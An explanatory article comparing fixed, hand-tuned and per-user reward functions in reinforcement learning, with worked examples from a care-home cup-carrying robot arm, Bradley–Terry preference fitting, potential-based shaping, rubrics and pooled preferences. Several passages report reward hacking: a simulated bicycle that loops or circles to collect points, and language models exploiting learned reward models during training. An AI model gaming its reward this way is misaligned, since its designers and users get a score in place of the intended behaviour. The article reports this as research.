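# Personalised and fixed reward functions: what each costs to write, tune and learn

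## How a reward function works, and how one is written or learned

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula called the reward function turns the outcome into a number, and a training procedure adjusts the machine so that high numbers become more frequent. Engineers use reward functions to train robot arms, game-playing programs and chatbots, and in each case someone has to decide what earns a high number. When a machine has many users and those users want different things from it, its makers can write one reward function for everyone, have a specialist adjust that function by hand for each user, or have the machine learn a separate one from each user's choices.

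### States, actions and rewards

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. The *action* is what the thermostat does next, either turning the heater on or turning it off. The *reward* is the number for that moment, 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule the thermostat learns for choosing an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70, otherwise off". At the start of training the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training strengthens the choices that led to more reward.

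Training maximises the *total reward* over a whole run. If five successive readings are 65, 67, 69, 71 and 70 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the total is 3. Heating a cold room brings no reward at first, so a machine that maximised only the next reward would gain nothing by starting. Many systems also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

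Chatbots fit the same scheme in a shortened form. The user's message is the state, the whole reply is the action, and the reply usually gets a single score.

The target doesn't have to be 70 degrees. A household that prefers 64 needs a different reward function, because a thermostat trained on the original one will keep that home too warm and still earn the maximum total reward.

### The reward and the real goal

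The reward used in training often differs from the measure by which the designer judges success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares programs that write reward functions automatically, illustrates the difference with a robot that handles a cube. The designer wants the robot to lift the cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. The measure of success is the share of attempts in which it does so, so eight successes in ten attempts give 0.8. The reward used in training may be a sum of points for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. Researchers often call the success measure "fitness", a term from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. In their framing, a good reward function is one that produces a policy with high fitness, whatever its formula.

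Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often *sparse*, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An untrained arm that moves at random will almost never hold a cube in the air for two seconds. Thousands of attempts score zero, and the training procedure cannot distinguish a near miss from a wild swing. Designers therefore substitute a *dense* formula, which gives points for partial progress.

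Booth and colleagues illustrate the substitution with a small game. A simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the creature is not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. In an earlier version of the game, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best-performing reward gave −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for a step spent hungry but not thirsty. The 0.04 difference rewards drinking, which is not part of the success measure but has to come before eating. This lets many learning algorithms find the solution sooner.

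The drawback is that the machine now trains on a slightly different goal. Mathematicians have proved that one class of additions leaves the best policy unchanged. The additions that designers improvise usually lack this guarantee, and experts often get them wrong.

### Features and weights

Most reward functions that people or programs write are weighted sums. The *features* are the aspects of behaviour being measured, and the *weights* set how much each one counts. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose reward has eight features, for its experiments. For a robot arm that carries coffee past a seated person, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers candidate features such as the distance from the arm to the person, the tilt of the cup and the distance to a laptop on the table.

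Two features are enough to show how such a formula behaves. Suppose an arm brings a cup to someone who cannot lift it unaided. Path A takes 4 seconds and passes 10 cm from the person's face. Path B takes 7 seconds and stays 25 cm away. Let the reward be

reward = −(seconds) + b × (centimetres from the face)

The weight on seconds is −1, and b is the weight on distance.

| | Seconds | Centimetres | Reward if b = 0.1 | Reward if b = 0.3 |
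|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 4 | 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Path B | 7 | 25 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

The weight b is the number of seconds a person would wait for one more centimetre of room. Path B takes three seconds longer than path A and gives fifteen more centimetres, so the two paths tie at b = 3/15 = 0.2. The arm should therefore take path A when b = 0.1 and path B when b = 0.3. Someone who hates having machinery near the face has a weight above 0.2, and someone who is thirsty and doesn't mind the arm being close has a weight below it.

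This simple formula keeps adding points for distance at 60 cm and 90 cm, although the person stopped caring long before. It also can't describe a person who mainly worries about spilled coffee, whatever the value of b, because it doesn't include tilt. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, observe that engineers typically hand-code the features and use a person's answers only to find the weights, so a poor set of features yields a poor model of the person however good the answers are. They use a neural network to learn additional features from the same answers. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible family of curves. Both approaches lose some of the simplicity that lets a person look at b and know what it means.

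### From choices to probabilities

Few people could state their own value of b. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people struggle to assign a numerical reward to a movement, and that many movements are too hard for them to demonstrate. So they show a person two movements and ask which is better. Each answer is called a *pairwise comparison*.

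Taken literally, a choice of path B over path A means that b is above 0.2. But people misjudge, get distracted and change their minds, so a literal reading would let one careless answer rule out the true value. The usual solution is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats each answer as a matter of probability:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_B − R_A))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two paths and e is about 2.718. With b = 0.3, path B has an advantage of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82%, that the person chooses path B. An advantage of zero gives 50%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. With b = 0.1, path A has the advantage of 1.5, so the probability of choosing path A is 82%.

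The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, while doubling both raises it from 82% to 95%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent a person's answers are, as well as what the person likes. The cup formula doesn't show this because it fixes the weight on seconds at −1. A practical system would normally fit that weight too.

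Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the Bradley-Terry model to the Elo system used in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952.

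The model assumes that people value every option on a single scale, so odds multiply. If someone prefers B to A at odds of 4 to 1, and C to B at 2 to 1, they must prefer C to A at 8 to 1. The model can't represent someone whose preferences run in a circle. It also doesn't allow for careless mistakes, because it predicts almost no errors when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time.

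### Fitting the weights

The standard way to find the weights from a person's answers is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make those answers most probable.

Suppose the person has chosen path B over path A. The arm then offers path C, which takes 12 seconds and stays 35 cm away, and the person chooses path B again. For any value of b, the model gives a probability for each choice, and multiplying the two gives the probability of both choices.

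| b | Chooses B over A | Chooses B over C | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 98% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 88% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 50% | 49% |

A finer search finds the peak near b = 0.34, where the two answers together have a probability of 74%. Two answers are very little evidence, and values some distance either side of the peak give them nearly the same probability.

With only the first answer, every increase in b makes the data more probable, so b has no finite best fit. The second answer fixes this because a very large b would make it improbable that the person declines to wait five more seconds for ten more centimetres. Hamilton and colleagues give the corresponding condition for ranking a set of items: however one divides them into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Many systems also add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the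 estimate finite even when the answers alone would not.

Computers do the same calculation with logarithms. For each answer they compute a loss,

loss = −log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

and adjust the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. An answer to which the model had given 82% adds 0.20 to the sum. The opposite answer, at 18%, would have added 1.70, so confident wrong predictions weigh heavily.

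The method also works without hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that scored short video clips, and they fitted it with this loss. For a chatbot, engineers take a language model, attach a final layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of replies where a person has picked the better one. A reward function fitted to preference data in this way is called a *reward model*. It stands in for the person, so the machine can train against it for millions of steps without further human input.

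### Where the method came from

Statisticians and psychologists have studied paired comparisons since the 1920s, but using them to train machines is recent. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert describes, people scored a machine's actions one at a time and the program learned a reward model from the scores. Around 2012, Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from preferences between whole trajectories, using weighted sums of hand-coded features in small problems.

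Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. Researchers began applying the technique to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

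Sadigh and colleagues wanted to learn how one particular person would like a car to drive. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and judged which clip showed it done better, and their own tastes were irrelevant.

### Fixed, retuned and personal rewards

Suppose a care home buys forty of the cup-carrying robot arms, one for each resident. With a *fixed reward*, the manufacturer picks a value, such as b = 0.2, and every resident gets the same trade-off between speed and distance. With hand retuning, a therapist who notices that one resident flinches raises b to 0.3 on that resident's robot arm and leaves the others unchanged. With a *personal reward*, the resident watches pairs of movements and picks one from each pair, and a program fits b to the answers.

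Hand retuning and a personal reward are easy to confuse because both may well produce the same 0.3 for the same resident. In hand retuning, the therapist has to judge the number afresh for each resident, whereas a personal reward is fitted to the resident's own answers, which take the resident time to give.

*Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, gives an example of a retunable formula. Its reward includes a preferred range for contact force, another for speed, and a penalty for repeated poking, each with a setting for how much the patient cares about it. Changing these settings adapts the robot to a different patient, but this is still a *written reward* because people chose its numbers without using preference data. Users may also do the retuning themselves. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which people chose a robot's voice, its gestures or the difficulty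 of its exercises.

A learned reward function can also be fixed, like the manufacturer's b = 0.2, in that every user gets the same one. The early reward models for language models were single functions fitted to comparisons pooled from many people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that this averages out opposing preferences.

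Learning one reward per group of users is a compromise between one reward for everybody and one for each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users with similar preferences into K groups and learns a reward for each group, and whoever runs the robots chooses K. In the care home, K = 1 gives a single shared reward, and K = 40 could give each resident their own.

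## The case for a reward written by people

A care home that buys forty cup-carrying arms with b = 0.2 can tell how they will behave by reading one line of the reward function. Each arm will take an extra second to stay five centimetres further from a resident's face. A manager who thinks that is too fast can object before the arms are used with any resident.

An engineer can also test the formula on awkward cases. Suppose the arm could swing past in one second and brush the resident's cheek. That path scores −1, while the 4-second and 7-second paths from the earlier example both score −2, so the formula gives the best score to the one path that nobody would accept. The check takes a minute by hand and involves no residents. From the result, the engineer can see that the formula needs a large penalty for coming closer than, say, 8 cm. Engineers can test a neural network on awkward cases too,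 but they can't tell which cases to try by reading its parameters.

A fixed formula also puts every resident on the same terms, though some may be happier with those terms than others. If one resident complains that the arm comes closer than it does next door, the home can check both machines against the same number. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to fleets of self-driving cars. It suggests that regulators could treat a large fleet as a common carrier, the legal category for businesses that must offer everyone fair and equal access, and that an outside body could set or oversee the fleet's performance targets.

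Nor does a fixed formula need a record of what each resident chose, so no such record can leak.

A written reward can also draw on expertise that users may lack. A patient who compares two answers about chest pain can say which is clearer, but often can't tell which is medically right. A doctor who writes the reward can make the medically right answer score higher.

### Potential-based shaping

People may miss the consequences of a formula even when they can read it, especially when a designer adds points for partial progress. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A bicycle has to pass through four positions to reach a goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds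 3 points for every move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it rolls forward and back, and it can repeat this forever without reaching the goal.

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for driving away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a machine scores highly on its reward but fails to do what its designer wanted.

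Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to pay for changes in position and to charge for undoing them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Let the bicycle's four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, let the goal have 0, and set γ = 1. A forward move between positions gains 3 and a backward move loses 3. The round trip now costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

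The general argument takes only a few lines. Over a run of T moves, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and every other intermediate potential cancels in the same way. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the run's first and last states. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). *TACO* (2026) notes that this is constant across policies. In the bicycle example, a run straight to the goal rises from 97 points to 106, and a run with one detour back and forth rises from 95 to 104. Both gain 9, so their ranking doesn't change.

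All final states must have the same potential. Otherwise, a machine might gain by ending a run somewhere that only looks close to success. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, under this condition, the guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong. It also holds when the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews such changing rewards in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and examines which guarantees still hold in modern training systems.

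A badly chosen potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several common learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's starting estimates of future reward. Experience can correct bad estimates, but this takes time. Even a sensible potential may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed over ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to rescaling and therefore easier to tune.

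The theorem helps the case for written rewards because it lets a designer state the goal in one place and add hints in another, knowing that the hints can't change which policy is best. But the hints also can't correct a mistake in the goal, such as a cup formula that leaves out spilled coffee.

### Reward reports

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues want designers to publish their choices in a document called a *reward report*. It would record what the system maximises, how its makers measure performance and how they expect it to fail. It would name the people affected and their means of redress. It would also list the features and measures that the designers rejected, include a changelog and specify which events should trigger a revision.

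For the cup-carrying arm, a report might record that the manufacturer chose b = 0.2 after trying 0.1 and 0.3, that it left out the cup's tilt because the arm had no suitable sensor, and that it would review the reward if it received three complaints of flinching in a month. A family unhappy with the arm could then dispute a particular decision.

Model cards, a familiar kind of documentation, describe finished models and their recommended uses. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue that a series of model cards would not record why the designers chose an objective or what evidence would change their minds. Systems in use also change how the people around them behave, so a reward that looked sensible at launch may not stay sensible. The designers therefore start a reward report before deployment and keep updating it.

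According to the white paper, these documents could also serve as "design receipts" that people harmed by a system use in court to connect the harm to a design choice. This is a prediction about how courts would treat the documents, and it depends on designers candidly recording the options they rejected.

Reward reports can cover learned rewards as well as written ones. The worked examples include Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and a film recommender. A company that fits a reward model to each user could report the model's purpose, data and known failures. But it couldn't print the reward itself in a form that a judge or a resident could follow, whereas the cup formula fits on one line.

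### Checkable rewards and rubrics

Since 2025, some of the best-known results in training language models have come from rewards that people can read. Critics of written rewards once found chatbots the easiest case to attack, because a one-line formula is plausible for a robot arm but harder to imagine for a chatbot.

The simplest rewards written by people check an answer automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards. One checks whether the answer is correct, by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against test cases. The other checks whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

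DeepSeek largely avoided learned reward models for this work because its researchers had seen models exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it used a reward model fitted to 66,000 pairs of replies. It applied these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, notes that simple accuracy rewards, which are written rules, leave little to exploit but can fail in corner cases.

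A *rubric* extends the written approach to answers that have no single correct form. It is a marking scheme, and a second language model, called the judge, decides whether a reply meets each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

"Rubrics as Rewards" gives essential rubric items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a medical question has one essential, one important and one optional item, a reply that meets all but the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

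Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors have written marking schemes for. They trained copies of a small model with different rewards and scored each copy on 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

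The comparison is somewhat biased towards rubrics, because the test also uses doctors' rubrics. The 34.8% came from the best-performing version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, not from the weighted sum, which is easier to inspect. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%.

In a related experiment, one generic checklist for every question did worse than a separate checklist for each question. This shows that a written reward can be highly specific without being personal, since the checklist depends on the question and not on who asks it.

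Experts' time is scarce, but writing a reward may take only a little of it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. When a rewrite scores badly, an engineer can see which criterion it failed. A reward that blended this rubric with an automatic measure of search quality improved one measure of retrieval by up to 6% over all-or-nothing rewards. The researchers work at the investment firm Vanguard and have financial services in mind, but they ran the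 experiments on a public set of general questions.

People can read the rubric, but its weak point is the judge, a language model that doesn't always apply it consistently. *RAR^2* (2026), from a team at Tencent and several universities, had a judge score the same replies repeatedly and found that more than 40% of the signals from rubric items on HealthBench were unstable. The team's method drops an item when the differences between replies are probably smaller than the variation in the judge's repeated scores. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 74.3% with this method, compared with 69.7% when every item was used. Repeated scoring can't detect a judge that is consistently too generous. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks for a criterion when the reply contains none of the required information.

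### Asking for more or less

None of this yet helps the resident who wants the arm to keep its distance. A setting is the obvious solution, but many of the qualities people care about are hard to turn into settings because they have no formula. For example, nobody knows how to write "walk softly" as a weighted sum of joint angles.

*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) avoids this by learning the quality once and giving every user a control for it. One example is a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night. The robot's builder takes a collection of movement clips and orders some of them by softness. A program fits a softness score to these orderings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. It then trains a reward function that takes a target score and gives higher rewards to movements closer to that target.

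The robot demonstrates a movement, and the user asks for more or less softness without seeing the numbers. The program adjusts the target by binary search, halving the range of possible values after each answer, and the robot tries again.

This is only partly a written reward, because a program fits the scores to data. But the builder's labels record which clip is softer, and people can agree on that even when they disagree about which clip they like. The same labels are reused for every later user. In the experiments, about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two qualities.

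Guan and colleagues drew 20 target behaviours at random for each of four simulated tasks and counted the answers needed to reach them. In their method, a user asks for "more" or "less" of a named quality. In a lane-changing task, the better version of it reached every target, after about three requests on average. A reward learned from pairwise comparisons also reached every target but needed about 162 answers. In a task with a simulated snake, the comparisons succeeded for only 5% of targets and the best version of their method for 85%. A request of this kind evidently carries far more information than a choice between two clips. However, the targets were combinations of qualities the program had already learned, and the experiment used hard-coded measures to judge success. It couldn't measure how often real users want something outside those qualities.

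The method also worked less well near the extremes. In one failed run, the program raised the target for step size, but the robot's steps did not get longer and the search got stuck there.

### Inverse reward design

Settings deal only with differences that the designer foresaw. To handle others, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the situations the designer had in mind.

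In one example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on ground made of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her formula doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight into it.

The inference starts with an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a formula if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the places she was thinking of:

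P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and V is the average total *true* reward that the robot would collect on Alice's test ground if it followed the formula she wrote. β measures her skill. At β = 0 she writes formulas at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one of the best.

The robot knows the written reward and wants the true one, so the next step is to turn the probability round with Bayes' rule:

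P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term is how plausible each candidate seemed beforehand. The program then computes how well each candidate true reward explains the formula Alice wrote. If she liked grass, she would probably have written a different formula, so candidates that reward grass become less probable. The test ground has no lava, so V is the same whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. Her formula therefore provides no evidence about lava, and those probabilities don't change.

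Weighing Alice's formula properly takes a lot of computation, because it means comparing the formula with every other one she could have written and working out how the robot would have behaved under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One compares the formula with only a sample of alternatives, and the other treats it as if Alice had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

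Finally, the robot has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point with each step, and the true value of a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. It can take a 5-step route that crosses one lava square or a 9-step route that avoids it.

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |

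If the robot chose by the average, it would still take the short route, as it would if it applied the formula literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case. This is the long route, whose worst case is −9, compared with −15 for the short route.

In their simulations, robots that reasoned in this way entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, although it did worse when a classifier had first assigned each square to one of the familiar categories. The designers in these tests were simulated, and the researchers left studies with people for later. Their worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar squares that would be good to enter, such as one containing gold. They suggest that the robot should ask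 the designer instead.

With this approach, the care home's arm would slow down or ask when it meets a resident unlike anyone in the manufacturer's tests, perhaps someone with a breathing tube. That would protect the resident from an arm applying the formula carelessly, but the arm still wouldn't learn what the resident prefers.

### What the designer left out

Critics of written rewards can raise the same objection to all these methods, that a setting covers only what someone thought to provide. Changing b, for example, does nothing for the resident who fears spilled coffee. Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about such gaps but can't fill them.

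People can find and fix the limits of an explicit reward. Anyone who reads the cup formula can see that it includes only time and distance. Once a resident complains about spills, an engineer can add a term for tilt, test it and record the change, and all forty arms improve. A personal reward fitted to the same two features would also leave out tilt, and the omission might be harder to notice, because the resident's fear of spills could show up as an unusual preference for distance.

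The reply is convincing when someone is looking for the missing feature and can name it. Alice could read her own formula and still not notice that it leaves out lava. A resident may dislike how a robot arm moves but be unable to say why, so the engineer doesn't know what to add. The resident could still pick the better of two movements.

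## The case for a reward learned from each person

A personal reward can be learned solely from a resident's choices between two movements. Supporters argue that people want different things from the same machine, and that they recognise what they like more easily than they can state it. They also argue that designers leave out features that matter to some users, and that once a company has built the shared part of a reward model, adding each user costs little.

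### Averages that suit nobody

Suppose one resident has b = 0.1 and another has b = 0.3. The first prefers the quick, close path A by 1.5 points, and the second prefers the slower, more distant path B by the same margin. If a manufacturer averages the two values to get b = 0.2, both paths score −2. If the arm then chooses at random, each resident gets the wrong path half the time.

Fitting one reward to their combined answers gives the same result. The first resident chooses path B 18% of the time and the second 82%, so half of the pooled answers favour B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means the two paths have equal reward. More answers from both residents would only strengthen this false conclusion.

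When users' preferences split unevenly, maximising a single pooled reward satisfies only the majority. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons gives short answers a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward always gives short answers, however small the advantage, so 40% of users never get the length they prefer.

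Engineers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/c), where c is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If short and long answers start out equally likely, the chatbot gives short answers 98% of the time at c = 0.1 and 60% of the time at c = 1. In the 60–40 mix, the chatbot chooses the length without regard to who is asking, so users get the length they want 52% of the time on average. That is worse than the 60% from always answering briefly, although the mix looks fairer. With a separate reward for each user, the chatbot could get the length right for all of them.

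*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, de Rijke and colleagues, 2017) fitted separate rewards to 1,135 museum visits by children and 3,559 by adults, using logs of which exhibits they viewed and for how long. Exhibits about death had a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, while architecture had 0.27 for children and −0.71 for adults. Food had the highest weight for both groups. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that people can share much of a reward and still disagree about the rest.

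### What a pooled reward learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a single Bradley–Terry reward learned from unlimited data from people with different preferences ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. This voting rule depends on how often people prefer an option, not on how much it matters to them.

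Their example is a chatbot that advises American school pupils on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without this information in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

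A better analysis of the same answers wouldn't help, because every comparison would come out the same way if the minority gained 2 units instead of 10, even though the average would then be a loss of 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't, in general, recover the ranking by average benefit. They also found that pooling gets this ranking right when people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every option.

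Pooling can also favour a compromise that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three types of reader, in equal numbers, judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either alternative. A pooled reward therefore ranks them first, although they have the lowest average. A better way of combining the answers could raise the average from 1 to 1.33. Giving each reader their favourite length would raise it to 3, which no single length can do.

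The pooled ranking depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136, by changing only this frequency.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*, the highest average benefit any single policy could give users divided by the average benefit the trained policy gives them. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. If each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, but no method can guarantee them more than about 40% of the highest attainable average benefit.

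Standard training on a pooled reward has a weaker guarantee, and its worst case can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting behaviour. Nash learning, which seeks a policy that gets at least half the votes against any other policy, achieves the β/2 limit. Ordinary groups of users may lose much less than these worst cases.

### Telling taste from noise

An even split between two answers has at least three possible explanations: half the users firmly prefer each answer, everyone is choosing almost at random, or nobody has a preference but the form forced them to pick. Only the first calls for personal rewards, but Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish the three.

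Two additions to the questionnaire would settle the matter. An option to abstain would show how many people have no preference, and asking each person the same question twice would separate lasting tastes from noise. Suppose half of a care home's residents have b = 0.1 and half have b = 0.3. Answers from two random residents disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same resident disagree only 30% of the time. The 20-percentage-point gap comes from lasting differences between residents. If everyone were choosing at random, both figures would be 50%.

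This calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If residents remember their first answer and repeat it, their tastes will look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to pick the best of three options reveals how rewards for different options rise and fall together, which pairwise comparisons can't do. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two answers by the same person allows an approximate correction towards the average reward. An exact method exists if every type of user answers every question, but it has to discard every question on which the types disagree. They suggest learning a reward for each type and then averaging them, which is more practical. So even a company that wants one fixed reward may have to learn several first.

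### A learned driving feature

All of this assumes that the reward can represent a person's taste, but the cup formula can't represent a fear of spills. Katz and colleagues tested whether a user's choices could also supply a missing feature.

The 15 participants, all licensed drivers, watched pairs of simulated manoeuvres near another car and chose the one they preferred. The hand-written part of the reward had four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, facing along the road and avoiding collisions. The researchers used 100 comparisons from each driver to fit the weights and to train a small neural network as a fifth feature. They used another 75 comparisons for testing.

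Adding a fifth feature to the four written ones improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the four written features already predicted best. With only those four, the best routes for nearly all the drivers were almost identical, and adding the fifth made them differ. One driver's network gave its highest values just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to keep up with traffic.

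The drivers didn't have to describe such preferences, which fits the argument that people recognise what they like more easily than they can state it. But the researchers didn't ask them to try, so the study can't show how much easier choosing was. When a quality has a name, asking for more or less of it can be much quicker than choosing, as Guan and colleagues found with simulated users. The argument is therefore most convincing for tastes that people have no words for.

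The network could use only the measurements the researchers gave it. At first these included the distance to the other car but not its direction, so the network couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind. After adding another measurement, the researchers found that the same driver preferred to be ahead. A care-home arm that couldn't sense the cup's tilt would similarly struggle to learn that someone was afraid of spills.

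The study also didn't test a fifth feature learned from all the drivers together. Most of the networks had learned features related to speed, heading and collision avoidance, so part of the improvement may have come from something that a better fixed reward could include for everyone.

### Interaction-grounded learning

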